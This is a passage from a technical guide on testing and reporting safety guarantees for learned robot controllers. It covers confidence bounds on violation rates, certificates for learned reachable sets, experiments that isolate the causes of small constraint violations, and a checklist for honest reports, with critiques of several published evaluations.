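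In one task, a simulated car had to avoid obstacles with an accepted risk of 0.5%. Over ten runs, the car violated the constraint in 1 of 1,604 steps (0.0623%), which Kandel and Moura describe as well within the accepted risk. If the steps had been independent, the 95% upper bound on the violation rate would have been 0.30%, low enough to show that the rate was below 0.5%.

But the steps within a run share one neural network, one random start and one route. If we count runs instead of steps, one in ten had a violation, with an exact 95% confidence interval of 0.25% to 44.5%. The data are therefore compatible with a car that clips an obstacle on four trips out of ten.

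The other task was to charge a simulated battery quickly without exceeding 3.6 volts. On average, 0.68% of steps were in violation, below the accepted risk of 2.5%. Seven of the ten runs contained at least one violation, and in one of those runs 4.0% of steps were in violation, above the accepted risk.

Ten runs of each task were enough to show that the margin helps. Without it, every drive and every charging run had violations, and one car went 2.6 m into an obstacle. Showing that violations are rare takes far more runs than showing that they have become less common.

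### Certificates for learned reachable tubes

The same binomial calculation can certify a set of states instead of a series of episodes. A backward reachable tube is the set of starting states from which a machine will hit something within a given time, whatever it does. Engineers find the tube with a value function, which gives the smallest clearance the machine would have from each starting state under the best possible control. A state with a positive value is outside the tube and therefore safe.

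Computing this function on a grid becomes impractical beyond about five state variables, so a tool called DeepReach trains a neural network to approximate it. The network's errors can make an unsafe state look safe. Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, bound how often this happens:

1. Raise the level. Accept a state as safe only if its learned value is at least some positive number, such as 0.1, instead of just above zero.
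2. Draw N states at random from the accepted set, and simulate a run from each with the controller that the network supplies.
3. Count the k runs that end in a collision.
4. Find the smallest p for which the sum of C(N, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ᴺ⁻ⁱ from i = 0 to k is at most β.

With confidence 1 − β, the unsafe share of the accepted set is then at most p. The sum in the last step defines the Clopper–Pearson upper limit, with all of β on the upper side.

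In the main example, three simulated cars steer to avoid one another, and the system has nine state variables. Of 3,684,118 sampled states, 731 led to a collision, or 0.0198%. At 90% confidence, at least 99.979% of the accepted set is safe, so at most 0.021% is unsafe. This bound is close to the observed share because the sample is so large.

An earlier version of the method allowed no collisions among the samples, so the level had to rise until none remained. Accepting a few collisions let Lin and Bansal certify a set about 45% larger. The certified safe share fell from 99.999% to 99.974%, which they describe as a small decrease in safety. The permitted unsafe share grew 26-fold, from 0.001% to 0.026%.

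Trying several levels makes a good result by chance more likely. Lin and Bansal mostly use a β of 10⁻¹⁶, so even after 100 levels the total risk of a false certificate would be at most 10⁻¹⁴. At 90% confidence, a certificate from the same search would be worthless.

They also derive the bound from conformal prediction, a machine-learning method for attaching error rates to predictions, and prove that both derivations give the same result. If a report presents a "scenario certificate" and a "conformal certificate" from the same samples, the two therefore count as a single piece of evidence.

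Certification can't compensate for a poor network. In a simulated rocket landing with no-go zones, no set of any size reached 99.99% safety. After Lin and Bansal retrained the network on the outcomes of simulated runs, they could certify a set with a volume of 0.19. On the same scale, the best set for the three cars reached 0.8.

The p in this certificate is a share of states, weighted by how the evaluator sampled them, not the chance of a collision per trip. If the unsafe states lie where the machine spends much of its time, collisions will be more frequent than one would expect from p. For the three cars, Lin and Bansal suspect that the network performs worst when one car is between the other two, which could be common in traffic. The simulations also left out worst-case disturbances, such as a gust that always pushes in the most harmful direction.

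### Depth and probability in one statement

An evaluator can bound the depth and the frequency of violations together by ranking the runs. Karg, Alamo and Lucia (2019), in *Probabilistic performance validation of deep learning-based robust NMPC controllers*, record the deepest violation of each run, or the closest approach to the limit if there was none. They set aside the r − 1 worst runs and take the worst remaining value as the level. With confidence 1 − β, a new run is worse than this level with a probability of at most p, provided that

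Σ C(N, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ᴺ⁻ⁱ ≤ β/M, summed from i = 0 to r − 1

N is the number of runs and M is the number of controllers compared. Setting aside more runs (a larger r) requires a larger N for the same p.

Suppose the wall robot's evaluator had decided before the test to set aside the three worst episodes. The fourth-worst depth is 18 mm. With M = 1 and 95% confidence, the probability that a new episode goes deeper than 18 mm is at most 0.77%. This bound is valid even though the 18 mm comes from the test data, because the evaluator fixed the rule for finding it in advance.

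Karg and colleagues applied the method to a simulated kite that tows a boat and has to stay at least 100 m high. It pulls hardest close to that limit. Neural networks imitated a predictive controller with one of four design margins, and each network flew the same 1,388 runs of 60 s. They chose r = 4, p = 2% and a confidence of 99.9999%:

| Design margin | Runs without a violation | Lowest point in the fourth-worst run | Average pull |
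|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 660 | 1.68 m too low | 227.5 kN |
| 2 m | 1,380 | 0.27 m too low | 226.0 kN |
| 4 m | 1,385 | 0.32 m above the limit | 224.2 kN |
| 6 m | 1,387 | 1.82 m above the limit | 222.2 kN |

Each row supports a statement about both the depth of violations and their probability. With the 2 m margin, for instance, the kite sinks no more than 0.27 m below its limit in at least 98% of runs. Karg and colleagues required the fourth-worst run to be free of violations, so only the two larger margins passed. Of the two, they preferred 4 m because it reduces the kite's pull less.

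The 2 m margin failed mainly because the required confidence level was so high. It had eight violations in 1,388 runs. At 95% confidence, after a correction for the four controllers, the upper bound on its violation probability is about 1.2%, below the acceptable limit of 2%.

Setting aside a few runs also makes it easier for a good controller to pass. With r = 1, the kite test would need only 761 runs, but a single violation would fail the controller. If the 4 m controller's true violation rate is the observed 3 in 1,388, it would pass this shorter test 19% of the time and the longer one 65% of the time.

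Gracia and colleagues extended the method to several measures of performance when they chose the back-off for their simulated chemical reactor. They considered 54 combinations of settings and two measures, one for constraint violations and one for the solver's workload. With r = 5, p = 3% and a confidence of 99.9999%, this required 1,156 runs. A single controller and a single measure would have needed 945. The other 53 candidates and the second measure added only 211 runs because the number of runs grows with the logarithm of M.

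For the chosen controller, they found with this confidence that the violation measure in a new run is at most 0.0045 with a probability of at least 97%. To compute the measure, they squared the amount by which each variable crossed its limit at each of the run's 100 sampling times, multiplied the squares by weights of 30 for temperature, 150 for concentration and 1 for output, and added everything up. The 0.0045 is therefore not a depth in any physical unit.

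Readers can still calculate a limit on the size of any violation. No term in the sum is negative, so no single reading can contribute more than the total of 0.0045. The temperature was therefore never more than √(0.0045/30) ≈ 0.012 °C above its ceiling of 117 °C at any sampling time. The same calculation limits the excess to at most 0.0055 mol/L for the concentration and 0.067 mol/h for the output. Without back-off the sum was 6.6753, which would allow the temperature to exceed its ceiling by up to 0.47 °C.

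Three of 1,000 fresh runs exceeded the level of 0.0045, while the bound allowed for about 30. The 97% guarantee applies to runs like these, which last just over two hours and include one change of target. It also applies to each measure separately, so the guaranteed minimum chance that a run stays within both levels is only 94%.

### Choosing on the test data

β must be divided by M because the best of many candidates may have been lucky. Suppose the wall robot's controller has 50 versions, each with a true violation probability of 0.3%. Each version has a 5% chance of completing 1,000 episodes without a violation. If the versions' results are independent, the chance that at least one has a clean record is 92%. Developers who pick that version and apply the rule of three will report that p is at most 0.3% with 95% confidence, even though they were very likely to find a clean record among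 the 50. Dividing β by 50 raises the bound to 0.69%. Alternatively, they can choose a version on one set of episodes and test it on 1,000 new ones, which keeps the bound for a clean record at 0.3%.

The same correction works for tolerances. If the evaluator lists eleven tolerances before the test and wants all eleven bounds to hold at once, the upper bound for three violations rises from 0.77% to about 1.1%. The correction can't be applied to a tolerance picked freely after seeing the depths, because nobody knows how many others the evaluator would have considered.

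### New conditions and the worst cases

All these bounds assume that future runs come from the same mix of conditions as the test. To see what happens when they don't, Karg and colleagues flew the controller with the 4 m margin in another 1,388 runs for each of three different distributions of wind, glide ratio and starting position. There were one, one and three violations, so the controller still met the requirement. But under the distribution with the longest tail, the fourth-worst run cleared the limit by only 0.04 m, compared with 0.32 m in the original test. These three checks don't show that the controller would meet the requirement under every other distribution.

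An upper bound for the whole mix can also be far too low for one part of it. If 50 of the wall robot's 1,000 episodes had been on wet floors and all 50 had been clean, the 95% upper bound for wet floors would be 5.8%. A customer whose floors are always wet should use that figure, even if the other 950 episodes were clean.

A low frequency also doesn't limit the depth of the violations that remain. In Kandel and Moura's battery task, one run exceeded the voltage limit in nine steps, but by no more than 3 millivolts. Another exceeded it in a single step, by 149 millivolts. Ranking the runs can limit the probability of exceeding a chosen depth, but not how far beyond it a violation goes. The wall test shows with 95% confidence that a new episode has at most a 0.3% chance of going deeper than 110 mm, but an episode that does could end at 111 mm or against the wall. A limit on the worst case has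 to come from physics, such as a mechanical stop or an error budget whose assumptions hold.

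## Testing whether small violations have the causes they are blamed on

Researchers often blame the last few violations on time steps, noise or model error without testing the explanation. An error budget limits the depth of a violation only while the budget's assumptions hold, and a depth within that limit doesn't prove that they held. For example, a programming fault and a sensor error can each send the wall robot 12 mm too far and look the same in the test record. Developers can test the explanation by reducing one suspected cause at a time and checking whether the depth falls as the theory predicts.

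### One cause at a time

This is easiest in simulation. The developers rerun the same starting states with the same random numbers, so any difference in depth comes from the change they made. The wall robot's 18 mm allowance consists of 8 mm for the sensor and 10 mm for speed errors, which leads to these predictions:

| Change | Expected result | What a different result means |
|---|---|---|
| Halve the filter's update period to 10 ms | The allowance stays at 18 mm | If violations shrink markedly, the robot responds to commands less directly than the budget assumes |
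| Tighten the solver's tolerance from 0.001 to 0.000001 m/s | Violations at most 0.2 mm shallower | The solver often stopped before it met its tolerance |
| Give the filter the true gap | No violation deeper than 10 mm | Speed errors exceed 0.05 m/s, or the budget omits a cause |
| Remove wheel slip and motor lag | No violation deeper than 8 mm | Sensor errors exceed 8 mm, or the budget omits a cause |
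| Remove both kinds of error | No violation beyond the solver's 0.2 mm | The program has a fault, or the budget omits a cause |
| Log every relaxed or unfinished optimization | None in the 37 shallow episodes | The budget doesn't cover the episodes that have one |

Most of these figures are upper limits, and a run can stay well inside them by luck. A constant error allows a stricter test. If the developers make the sensor read 8 mm too high and switch off the speed errors, the robot should settle 8 mm past its limit, and a 4 mm error should make it settle 4 mm past. Any other result means that the budget converts sensor error to depth incorrectly.

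It also helps to start with no errors and add them one by one. If the sensor error alone causes an 8 mm violation and the speed error alone causes 10 mm, but together they cause 30 mm, the errors amplify each other, which the budget does not account for.

The developers can't switch off wheel slip on the real robot, but they can let the filter use the evaluator's instrument, which is accurate to 2 mm and so lowers the allowance from 18 mm to 12 mm. They can also record the real speed errors and feed them into the simulation, as Alan and colleagues did with their truck.

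### Time steps and numerical errors

"Discretization" can refer to either the period for which the controller holds each command or the time step a simulator uses to calculate motion. A real robot has only the first, so developers should vary the two separately.

When a machine has other errors as well, shortening the update period should reduce only the part due to sampling. The safety condition in *Safety-Critical Control Synthesis for Unknown Sampled-Data Systems via Control Barrier Functions* (2021) contains a sampling term proportional to e^(ΘT) − 1, where T is the update period and Θ is a constant. For short periods this is nearly proportional to T, so halving the period roughly halves the term. Other terms come from having limited data about the machine and don't depend on the period. Similarly, the bound in *Local Safety Filters for Networked Systems via Two-Time-Scale Design* (2026)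 has one part that vanishes as the filter gets faster and another, due to estimation error, that doesn't.

Suppose a robot's deepest violation is 12 mm with a time step of 40 ms, 8 mm with 20 ms and 6 mm with 10 ms. Each time the time step is halved, the part of the violation above 4 mm also halves. At 20 ms, the time step therefore accounts for 4 mm, and something else causes the other 4 mm. Two measurements wouldn't have been enough to show this, because a straight line fits any two points.

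Changing the time step can also change the safety margin and the effect of sensor noise. In *Timely Activation of Safety Filters via One-Step Reachability Expansion* (2026), some runs failed at every time step tested, but more succeeded at 0.2 s than at 0.1 s, probably because the method adds a safety margin that grows with the step. Faster updates can also average out random sensor noise. The wall robot's time step causes no violations, but shortening it from 20 ms to 10 ms would still reduce the effect of this noise from 23% to 16% of the sensor's standard deviation. Developers should therefore keep the margin fixed and switch off the noise during this test.

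The simulator's step size should also stay constant within each run. *Co-simulation errors due to step size changes* (2025) describes coupled simulators in which the error depended on changes in the step size rather than on the size itself. In one case, a variable step gave larger errors than a fixed step, even though the variable step was never longer than the fixed one.

The planner in *Exact-Safe MPPI* (Coker and Cui, 2026) simulates many candidate routes for a vehicle, and a safety filter corrects the commands both in these simulations and during the actual drive. The safety theorem covers only continuous time, and with a long time step the simulated vehicle can leave the safe set even when the continuous motion would not. As expected, shortening the step reduced these errors, and at 2 ms the executed paths stayed inside the set. But the paper doesn't report how deep the violations were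 at each step size, so readers can't check whether the depth fell in proportion to the step. The filter also ran at every step, so shorter steps meant that each command was held for less time. The result therefore doesn't separate errors in the simulated motion from the effect of holding a command too long.

Their explanation for another group of violations is less convincing. For comparison, they tested an older filter that combines all constraints into one smooth function, the soft minimum. The soft minimum is always slightly lower than the true minimum, which is the value for the most restrictive constraint, and a parameter s controls how close the two are. On a map with nine constraints, they made 400 runs with each value of s. There were no violations with s at 5, 20 or 50, but 34 at 200 and 53 at 1,000.

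Coker and Cui blame the small violations on the difficulty of evaluating the soft minimum accurately where several constraints are almost equally restrictive. But the soft minimum also acts as a design margin. Where two constraints are equally restrictive, it lies (ln 2)/s below the true minimum, so raising s from 50 to 1,000 cuts this margin from 0.014 to 0.0007. The larger margin may have covered time-step errors that the smaller one does not. They could distinguish the two explanations by rerunning the tests at s = 1,000, once with more precise arithmetic and once with a shorter time step.

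### Gaps that a finer step can't close

Guo, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control*, steer groups of simulated robots with two layers of control. A learned planner gives each robot a short-term goal, and a fixed controller turns that goal into commands that should prevent collisions. Under their theorem, no robot ever breaks its limits. In the main experiments, between 0.13% and 1.42% of robots did. The paper, from June 2026, names four causes:

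| Named cause | Does a finer step help? | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Time steps | Yes, the error is roughly proportional to the step | Halve the step |
| Ignored neighbours: each robot considers only the three nearest objects | No, the other objects get no guarantee | Let each robot consider every object |
| Too many active constraints: a robot on a plane can satisfy at most two exactly at the same time | No, with more than two the controller finds only a compromise | Log the number of active constraints before each violation |
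| Partial observation: each robot estimates the states of its neighbours | No, the estimates are still wrong | Supply the true positions and velocities |

The guarantee's proof doesn't apply when the controller ignores neighbours or has surplus constraints. Estimation errors also break an assumption, but if developers knew an upper limit on them, they could convert them into an allowance. Guo and colleagues report no test of any of the four causes and don't say how deep the violations were.

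The tests can also interfere with one another. In the tasks on a plane, each robot shares the space with two other robots and three obstacles. If it considered all five, it would no longer ignore any neighbours, but more than two constraints could be active at once more often.

Two other results in the paper offer indirect evidence. When Guo and colleagues replaced the learned planner with a simple rule that drives each robot toward its goal, violations were 2 to 14 times as common, although the fixed controller was the same. The theorem covers any planner, so both rates should have been zero. The difference suggests that the learned planner keeps robots out of situations in which the guarantee fails, but it is consistent with all four causes. The researchers also tested groups of up to 21 robots, and nearly all robots stayed safe even though each ignored far more neighbours. This is only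 weak evidence against ignored neighbours as the main cause, because the ignored objects are always farther away than the three nearest.

The list may also be incomplete. The proof assumes that a suitable command within the motors' limits always exists, and Guo and colleagues don't discuss what happens when none does.

*VLPSA* (2026) presents a safety filter for robots that handle objects and examines the collisions that still occurred in simulation. Some involved obstacles that the robot had never observed, and others involved an object that slipped in the gripper. Noiseless perception prevents neither kind of collision, so a developer who wants to rule out perception as the cause has to supply the true position of every object, including the hidden ones.

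### Explanations from real machines

On a real machine, several causes act at once. In *Safe Quadrotor Navigation using Composite Control Barrier Functions*, Harms, Jacquet and Alexis (2025) flew a quadrotor through a cluttered hallway with a filter that had to keep it at least 0.5 m from every mapped obstacle point. The quadrotor kept that distance throughout, but the filter's barrier function h, which also depends on the quadrotor's motion, slightly crossed zero at times. Harms and colleagues say this is expected in a real system because of modelling errors and changing observations. They show a plot of h over time but give no error bound and no test that isolates a cause.

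Their h is also a soft minimum. With their settings, it lies about 1.4 below the true minimum, in the units of h, when two obstacle points are equally restrictive, and lower still when there are more. The true minimum stayed positive throughout the flight, so the crossings were harmless and used up only part of this built-in margin. But the theorem guarantees that h itself never falls below zero, so at least one of its assumptions failed.

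The flight log could help narrow down the cause. The filter ran 100 times a second, but its list of obstacles changed only ten times a second. If h drops suddenly whenever the list changes, the observations are the cause. If h drifts down between changes, the cause is more likely a model error or a disturbance.

In a second flight, through a forest in a slight wind, h was often below zero, although the quadrotor again kept its distance from obstacles. Harms and colleagues blame the disturbances for the negative values. But this flight also had different obstacles and an operator who was trying to crash the quadrotor, so comparing it with the first flight doesn't isolate the effect of the wind.

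*Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching* (2026) has the same difficulty but treats it more cautiously. The events it calls "constraint holds" occurred only on the real robot, and it lists estimated geometry, delayed movements and variation between operators' movements as possible reasons. The simulation also used a different task and tool, so comparing it with the real robot can't show which of these differences mattered.

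### Relaxed and inactive filters

Sometimes no available command satisfies all of a safety filter's constraints. Many filters include a slack variable so that the solver always returns a command. The slack measures how far that command falls short of the constraints, and the filter's guarantee does not hold when the slack is positive. If this infeasibility caused the violations, the logged slack will be positive before each one. A violation that follows many steps with zero slack has another cause.

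A filter can also fail without any slack. *Practical Considerations for Discrete-Time Implementations of Continuous-Time Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2024) and *Preventing Inactive CBF Safety Filters Caused by Invalid Relative Degree Assumptions* (2024) describe filters that become inactive, for example when the designer wrongly assumes that the command affects h immediately. The filter then lets a bad command through and may not be able to correct it at the next step. The log should therefore include how strongly the command affects h.

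Kushwaha and Biron (2026), in *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning*, record slack separately from violations. Their filter predicts the next value of h with a model learned from data, and requires

predicted next h ≥ 0.1 h + ρ

Here ρ is a margin for model error that covers 95% of the errors on data held back for this purpose. For a cart that balances a pole, ρ was 0.0009 and the reported violation rate was zero in all three training runs. For a two-legged walker with a speed limit, ρ was 0.698 and the walker exceeded the limit in 37% of steps. Its lowest h was −7.81, about 11 times as far from zero as ρ.

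The theorem's guarantee requires zero slack at every step and a model error that never exceeds ρ. In the walker runs, the filter frequently needed slack, and the margin was designed to cover only 95% of model errors. The theorem therefore never applied to these runs, and the 37% violation rate neither supports nor refutes it. The violations shouldn't be read as occasional failures of a guarantee that usually held.

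Kushwaha and Biron attribute the failure partly to the filter being disabled after a violation. Once h is far enough below zero, the right-hand side of the condition is negative, and they conclude that any command satisfies it. Their formula implies the opposite. At h = −7.81, the right-hand side is −0.781 + 0.698 = −0.083, so the filter requires h to rise to at least −0.083 in a single step. The walker almost certainly can't slow down that fast, so the solver has to use slack. The log fits this explanation better, because a condition that any command satisfies would never need slack. On either explanation, the guarantee no longer holds once the walker is this far over its limit.

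The zero of h for the cart also needs checking. The cart had to stay within 0.2 m of the centre, so it was never more than 0.4 m from either limit while it obeyed this rule. The paper gives a minimum h of about 1.9, so h can't be that distance in metres.

Another experiment with the walker shows why a lower violation rate isn't enough to confirm a cause. When Kushwaha and Biron changed the factor in the condition from 0.1 to 0.3, the rate fell to 6.7%. But the walker had hardly learned to walk, and its average reward fell from 2,607 to about 26. Developers who test a cause should check that the machine still does its task and gets close to its limit.

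### Replacing a learned part

If developers suspect that a neural network's errors are causing small violations, they can replace its answer with a calculated one. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) did this while training a simulated car. It used two filters, both of which could override the car's commands with those of a learned fallback controller. The approximate filter used a network to judge whether the car's state was safe. The valid filter simulated the proposed command followed by the fallback controller, and accepted the command only if the car could safely come almost to a stop within 100 steps.

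With the valid filter, the car had no violations in five training runs on each of two tasks. With the approximate filter it had some, which Oh and colleagues attribute to the network's errors. The comparison supports this explanation, because the filters differed mainly in how they checked for safety. Neither filter benefited from a scoring tolerance, because an episode ended as soon as the car came within 20 mm of an obstacle or wall.

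The experiment doesn't test for model error, because the valid filter made its predictions with a simulator and the car also drove in simulation. The number of violations with the approximate filter also depended on how high the network's safety rating had to be. Oh and colleagues tried several thresholds and kept the one that best combined high reward with few violations. A stricter threshold might have prevented more violations.

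### The 40 wall episodes

The 37 shallow episodes are within the wall robot's 18 mm allowance. To test whether the listed errors caused them, the developers can repeat the runs from the same starting positions with the filter using the evaluator's instrument instead of the range sensor. If the sensor was a main cause, the violations should become shallower, and none should exceed 12 mm. If they stay as deep as before, the 37 episodes still don't contradict the theorem, but something other than the sensor caused them, and the developers can't assume that this other cause will never push the robot deeper than 18 mm.

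The three deep episodes contradict the 18 mm allowance whatever the tests show and however low the violation rate is. To find the failed assumption, the developers can use the logs to check each step in order. They first compare the true gap with the range sensor's reading, which should agree to within 8 mm. They then check that the filter calculated the right speed limit from that reading, that the solver finished, and that the robot's actual speed was within 0.05 m/s of the command. The first check that fails shows where the error started.

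Suppose part of the wall is glass, and the range sensor read 100 mm too high there. Adding the 10 mm for speed errors would make the allowance 110 mm, enough to cover all 40 episodes. The developers could publish that larger allowance if the robot's users can accept a gap of 0.39 m, or they could restrict the 18 mm claim to walls without glass and test it again. They can't keep the 18 mm claim for all walls and dismiss the three episodes as a 0.3% remainder.

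## Writing the report and judging someone else's

To check a guarantee against a test, readers need to know the scoring tolerance, what the evaluator counted, the maximum violation depth, and the unit of depth. Published evaluations of learned controllers often omit at least one of these, and sometimes the most prominent percentage doesn't measure safety.

### What published evaluations state and omit

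In 2021, Yuan and colleagues plotted the share of time spent in violation without giving a scoring tolerance or the depth of the violations. Their software returns the value of every constraint at every time step, so anyone who reruns the tests can log the depths.

Newer suites for safe reinforcement learning mostly record an average cost. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) provides the best-known set of test tasks, and *OmniSafe* (2023) presents a library of training algorithms with results on such tasks. Each result is an average reward and an average cost, both with a plus-or-minus figure, such as a cost of 74.57 ± 84.9. Costs can't be negative, so if 84.9 is a standard deviation, some results were far above the average. Readers can't tell from these figures how many episodes contained a violation.

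The OmniSafe documentation also plots the distribution of costs during training and discusses the "extremes", meaning the largest violations, but the plots leave out data points beyond three standard deviations. If the wall robot's evaluator applied this filter to the maximum depths of all 1,000 episodes, counting clean episodes as zero, it would remove every episode deeper than about 15 mm, including those that reached 60, 75 and 110 mm.

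In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) built a faster suite modelled partly on Safety-Gymnasium. They call a trained controller safe if its cost per episode, averaged over 128 episodes, stays below 25. In some tasks the cost of a violation grows with its depth, while in others, such as those with a speed limit, every violating step adds the same amount. The limit of 25 therefore permits different behaviour in different tasks. If each forbidden footstep adds 1 to the cost, a robot that takes 24 of them in every episode still counts as safe.

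The same researchers were unusually careful about repeated training, running each method up to 20 times and measuring how uncertain the final score was. With two training runs, the 95% interval extended about 90% of the mean to either side, and with five it extended 22%. On two tasks, three runs gave a narrower interval than 20 did, because the first three happened to have similar scores.

A high success rate may not measure whether a controller met its constraints. Benazet, Ricca and colleagues (2025), in *Learning-based Approximate Model Predictive Control for an Impact Wrench Tool*, trained a network to imitate a predictive controller for a power tool that tightens bolts with hammer blows. They report a 97.99% success rate over 35,000 simulated trajectories. A trajectory succeeds if the network's output always differs from the original controller's by less than 2% of the output range.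 About 700 trajectories failed, but the paper doesn't show whether the hammer passed its 12 mm position limit in any of them. Even a perfect imitation could pass the limit, because the original controller may relax it when it finds no other solution.

There is much less evidence about the limit itself. In a simulation of 40 consecutive impacts, the network kept the hammer within 12 mm, while an older speed controller repeatedly failed to. On the real tool, the network ran for about a second under moderate resistance. It caused no violation, but neither did the older controller just before it.

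In *Statistically Consistent Approximate Model Predictive Control*, Milios, Wabersich and colleagues (2025) simulated a robot moving at constant speed past a round obstacle. They ran 500 trajectories of 100 steps with each controller and counted violations, meaning states inside the obstacle. Their network had 108 violations, and the slower reference controller it approximates had 185. The reference controller's violations were milder, however, with an average penalty of 0.02 against the network's 0.09. The penalty is itself the output of a neural network, so readers can't convert it to a distance.

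They also can't tell how many trajectories had a violation. The robot moves forward by at least 0.025 per step, and the obstacle is 1 unit wide, so a single trajectory can contribute at most 41 states. The 108 states therefore came from between 3 and 108 trajectories, or 0.6% to 21.6% of the total. Some of these violations may have been unavoidable, since a trajectory could start too close to the obstacle for any controller to miss it.

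Clement, Farsang and colleagues (2026) report the cleanest result in *Safe Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control Without Expert Demonstrations*. They tested neural controllers with a safety filter on four simulated machines and found no violations in 3,000 episodes per controller. Without the filter, 0.6% to 7.0% of episodes had a violation, so the test was hard enough to produce failures.

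But the simulated machines followed exactly the equations that the filter uses for its predictions, and every episode began with a plan already known to be safe. Under these conditions the theorem rules out violations, so the count of zero violations mainly shows that the program works as the proof describes. For two of the four machines, one of the theorem's assumptions rests on a check at sampled states. The paper's ε sets how much a new plan's cost may exceed the stored backup plan's, not the depth of a violation.

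Deng and colleagues come closest to a complete record. They report a limit, a unit and a numerical tolerance for each task, but they don't report the deepest violation.

| Evaluation | Scoring tolerance | Unit of depth | What it counts | Maximum depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | Not stated | None given | Share of time | Only by rerunning the tests |
| *OmniSafe* | None apart from a cost limit | Cost | Average cost | No |
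| Tomilin and colleagues | None apart from a cost limit of 25 | Cost, defined differently in each task | Average cost per episode | No |
| Benazet and colleagues | Not stated | Metres, in plots | Trajectories with accurate imitation | Only from plots of short runs |
| Milios and colleagues | Zero | Learned penalty | States inside the obstacle | No |
| Clement and colleagues | Not stated | None given | Episodes | Zero with the filter, not stated without it |
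| Deng and colleagues | Stated for each task | Pixels, metres or simulator units | Episodes | No |

### What to put in the report

A report that lets readers check the safety claim contains these items, in this order:

1. **The constraint function h and its units.** Without them, a depth or a tolerance has no physical meaning.
2. **The design margin η, the scoring tolerance ε and the guarantee allowance m, each with its source.** They do different jobs, and "a 20 mm margin" could be any of them.
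3. **The date on which the evaluator fixed ε.** Otherwise, readers can't rule out a choice made to suit the results.
4. **The strict and tolerance-adjusted rates side by side, per episode and per time step.** The difference shows how much the tolerance excludes.
5. **The maximum depth and the longest duration.** Two robots with the same rate can differ greatly in both.
6. **The number of independent episodes, with an interval for each rate.** A clean record over ten episodes proves far less than one over 10,000.
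7. **A separate description of every violation deeper than m.** One is enough to contradict the guarantee, so each needs an explanation.

An average depth can't replace the maximum in item 5, because a controller can lower its average by committing more tiny violations. *Markovian Dynamics Enforcer* (2026), a study of learned vehicle models, reports the share of steps in violation and the average size of the violations, with separate figures for state limits and control limits. In one case, the average was 0.0030712 for the state limits alone and 0.0030689 for both kinds together. The combined figure is lower because it includes violations of the control limits, which averaged about 10⁻¹⁰.

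The number of episodes in item 6 can also mislead if some of them leave the controller nothing to do. In Deng and colleagues' cube task, the cube started close enough to its goal in 388 of the 997 test tasks. Their published figures imply that all the violations came from the other 609 tasks, where the violation rate was 3.8% for the original controller and 1.9% with their method. Over all the tasks, the rates were 2.3% and 1.1%. Readers can calculate the higher rates because Deng and colleagues state how many tasks started with the cube close enough to its goal.

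A report on a machine with several constraints should give separate results for each. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) divides the constraints into hard and soft ones. It reports no hard-constraint violations in 5,000 simulated episodes, which puts the 95% upper bound on the share of episodes with a violation at about 0.06% if the episodes were independent. For the soft constraints, it gives the share of time in violation. This was close to zero for the limits on joint torque and speed, but for one other constraint it rose from 11.66% on the easiest terrain to 15.14% on the hardest. An average over all constraints would have hidden these differences.

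They also retrained the robot without some of the constraints. Removing one of them raised the share of time the robot spent violating it from 6.45% to 52.91%. This shows that the low figure came from the training and that the task gave the robot an incentive to break the rule.

Some rules have violations that don't vary in size, which makes the report shorter. In *Neuro-symbolic Action Masking for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an episode counts as a violation if it contains even one forbidden action, and the violation rate fell to "near zero" during training. Because no tolerance applies, readers only need the number of violating episodes and the stage of training they come from.

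### The wall test, reported twice

The shortest report of the wall test is "0.0045% violations". The figure is correct, but a reader who takes it for a share of episodes will expect one violation in about 22,000 episodes, although the robot broke its limit in one episode out of 25.

For the full version, suppose the evaluator set ε before the test by adding the instrument's 2 mm error to the 18 mm allowance. Suppose also that the longest violation lasted 0.8 s, and that glass did cause the three deep violations, as in the earlier example. The report could then read:

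> The robot must stay at least 0.50 m from the wall (h = gap − 0.50 m). The filter had no design margin (η = 0), and the error budget allows violations up to m = 18 mm. Before the test, the evaluator set the tolerance ε to 20 mm (m plus 2 mm instrument error). The real robot broke the limit in 40 of 1,000 independent 20 s episodes (4.0%, 95% interval 2.9% to 5.4%), and in three of those 40 it did so by more than ε (0.3% of all episodes, 0.06% to 0.87%). It spent 0.06% of the total time past the limit and 0.0045% past it by more than ε. The longest violation lasted 0.8 s. The three violations above ε, of 60, 75 and 110 mm, contradict the guarantee. All three happened beside glass, where the range sensor read up to 100 mm too high, so the guarantee no longer covers glass walls.

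The 0.0045% is still there, but readers can now see which violations it leaves out.

### Real machines and clean simulations

Researchers who test real machines may object that strict counts put them at a disadvantage. A simulated controller with perfect sensors can have a violation rate of zero, while a hardware test finds a few shallow violations. A reviewer who ranks the two by strict rate will favour the simulation, and researchers will learn to skip the hardware test or choose a generous tolerance.

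Such a ranking is unfair, but a tolerance is a poor remedy because it hides how the real machine's errors affect its safety. It's better to give the simulated machine the same errors. With the wall robot's sensor and speed errors, a simulated robot with the same filter could also go 18 mm too far.

Small measurement errors can greatly change a simulated result. Clement and colleagues added noise to the measured joint positions and speeds of their simulated robot arm. Errors of at most 0.001 radians (about 0.06°) in position and 0.001 radians per second in speed lowered the conventional predictive controller's success rate by 49 percentage points. Their neural controller, tested without its filter, kept its success rate of 91.3% with errors ten times as large. They state that these tests don't extend the guarantee to noisy measurements.

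A strict count also needn't treat the instrument's measurement errors as violations by the machine, since the evaluator can report borderline readings as undecided. Reporting how many violations stay within m is fair to the hardware too, because it keeps readers from mistaking the wall robot's 37 shallow violations for failures of the theorem.

Real machines can also pass strict tests. Lunardi and colleagues guided a real robot arm toward obstacles by moving its target, and plotted its distance from the obstacles and from its own limits over time. Both distances stayed positive. A third curve, for whether the arm was in its safe set, also stayed positive, but it is a neural network's estimate. One demonstration can't show how rare violations are, but the plot shows how close the arm came to one, which a violation rate of zero would not.

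Reviewers should compare hardware results with other hardware results, and simulation results with those from simulations that include similar errors. If a paper has both kinds of test, their results should be in separate rows.

### Questions for a reviewer

When a paper gives only a tolerance-adjusted rate, a reviewer can ask:

- What is ε in physical units, and does the rule permit any further violation before ε applies?
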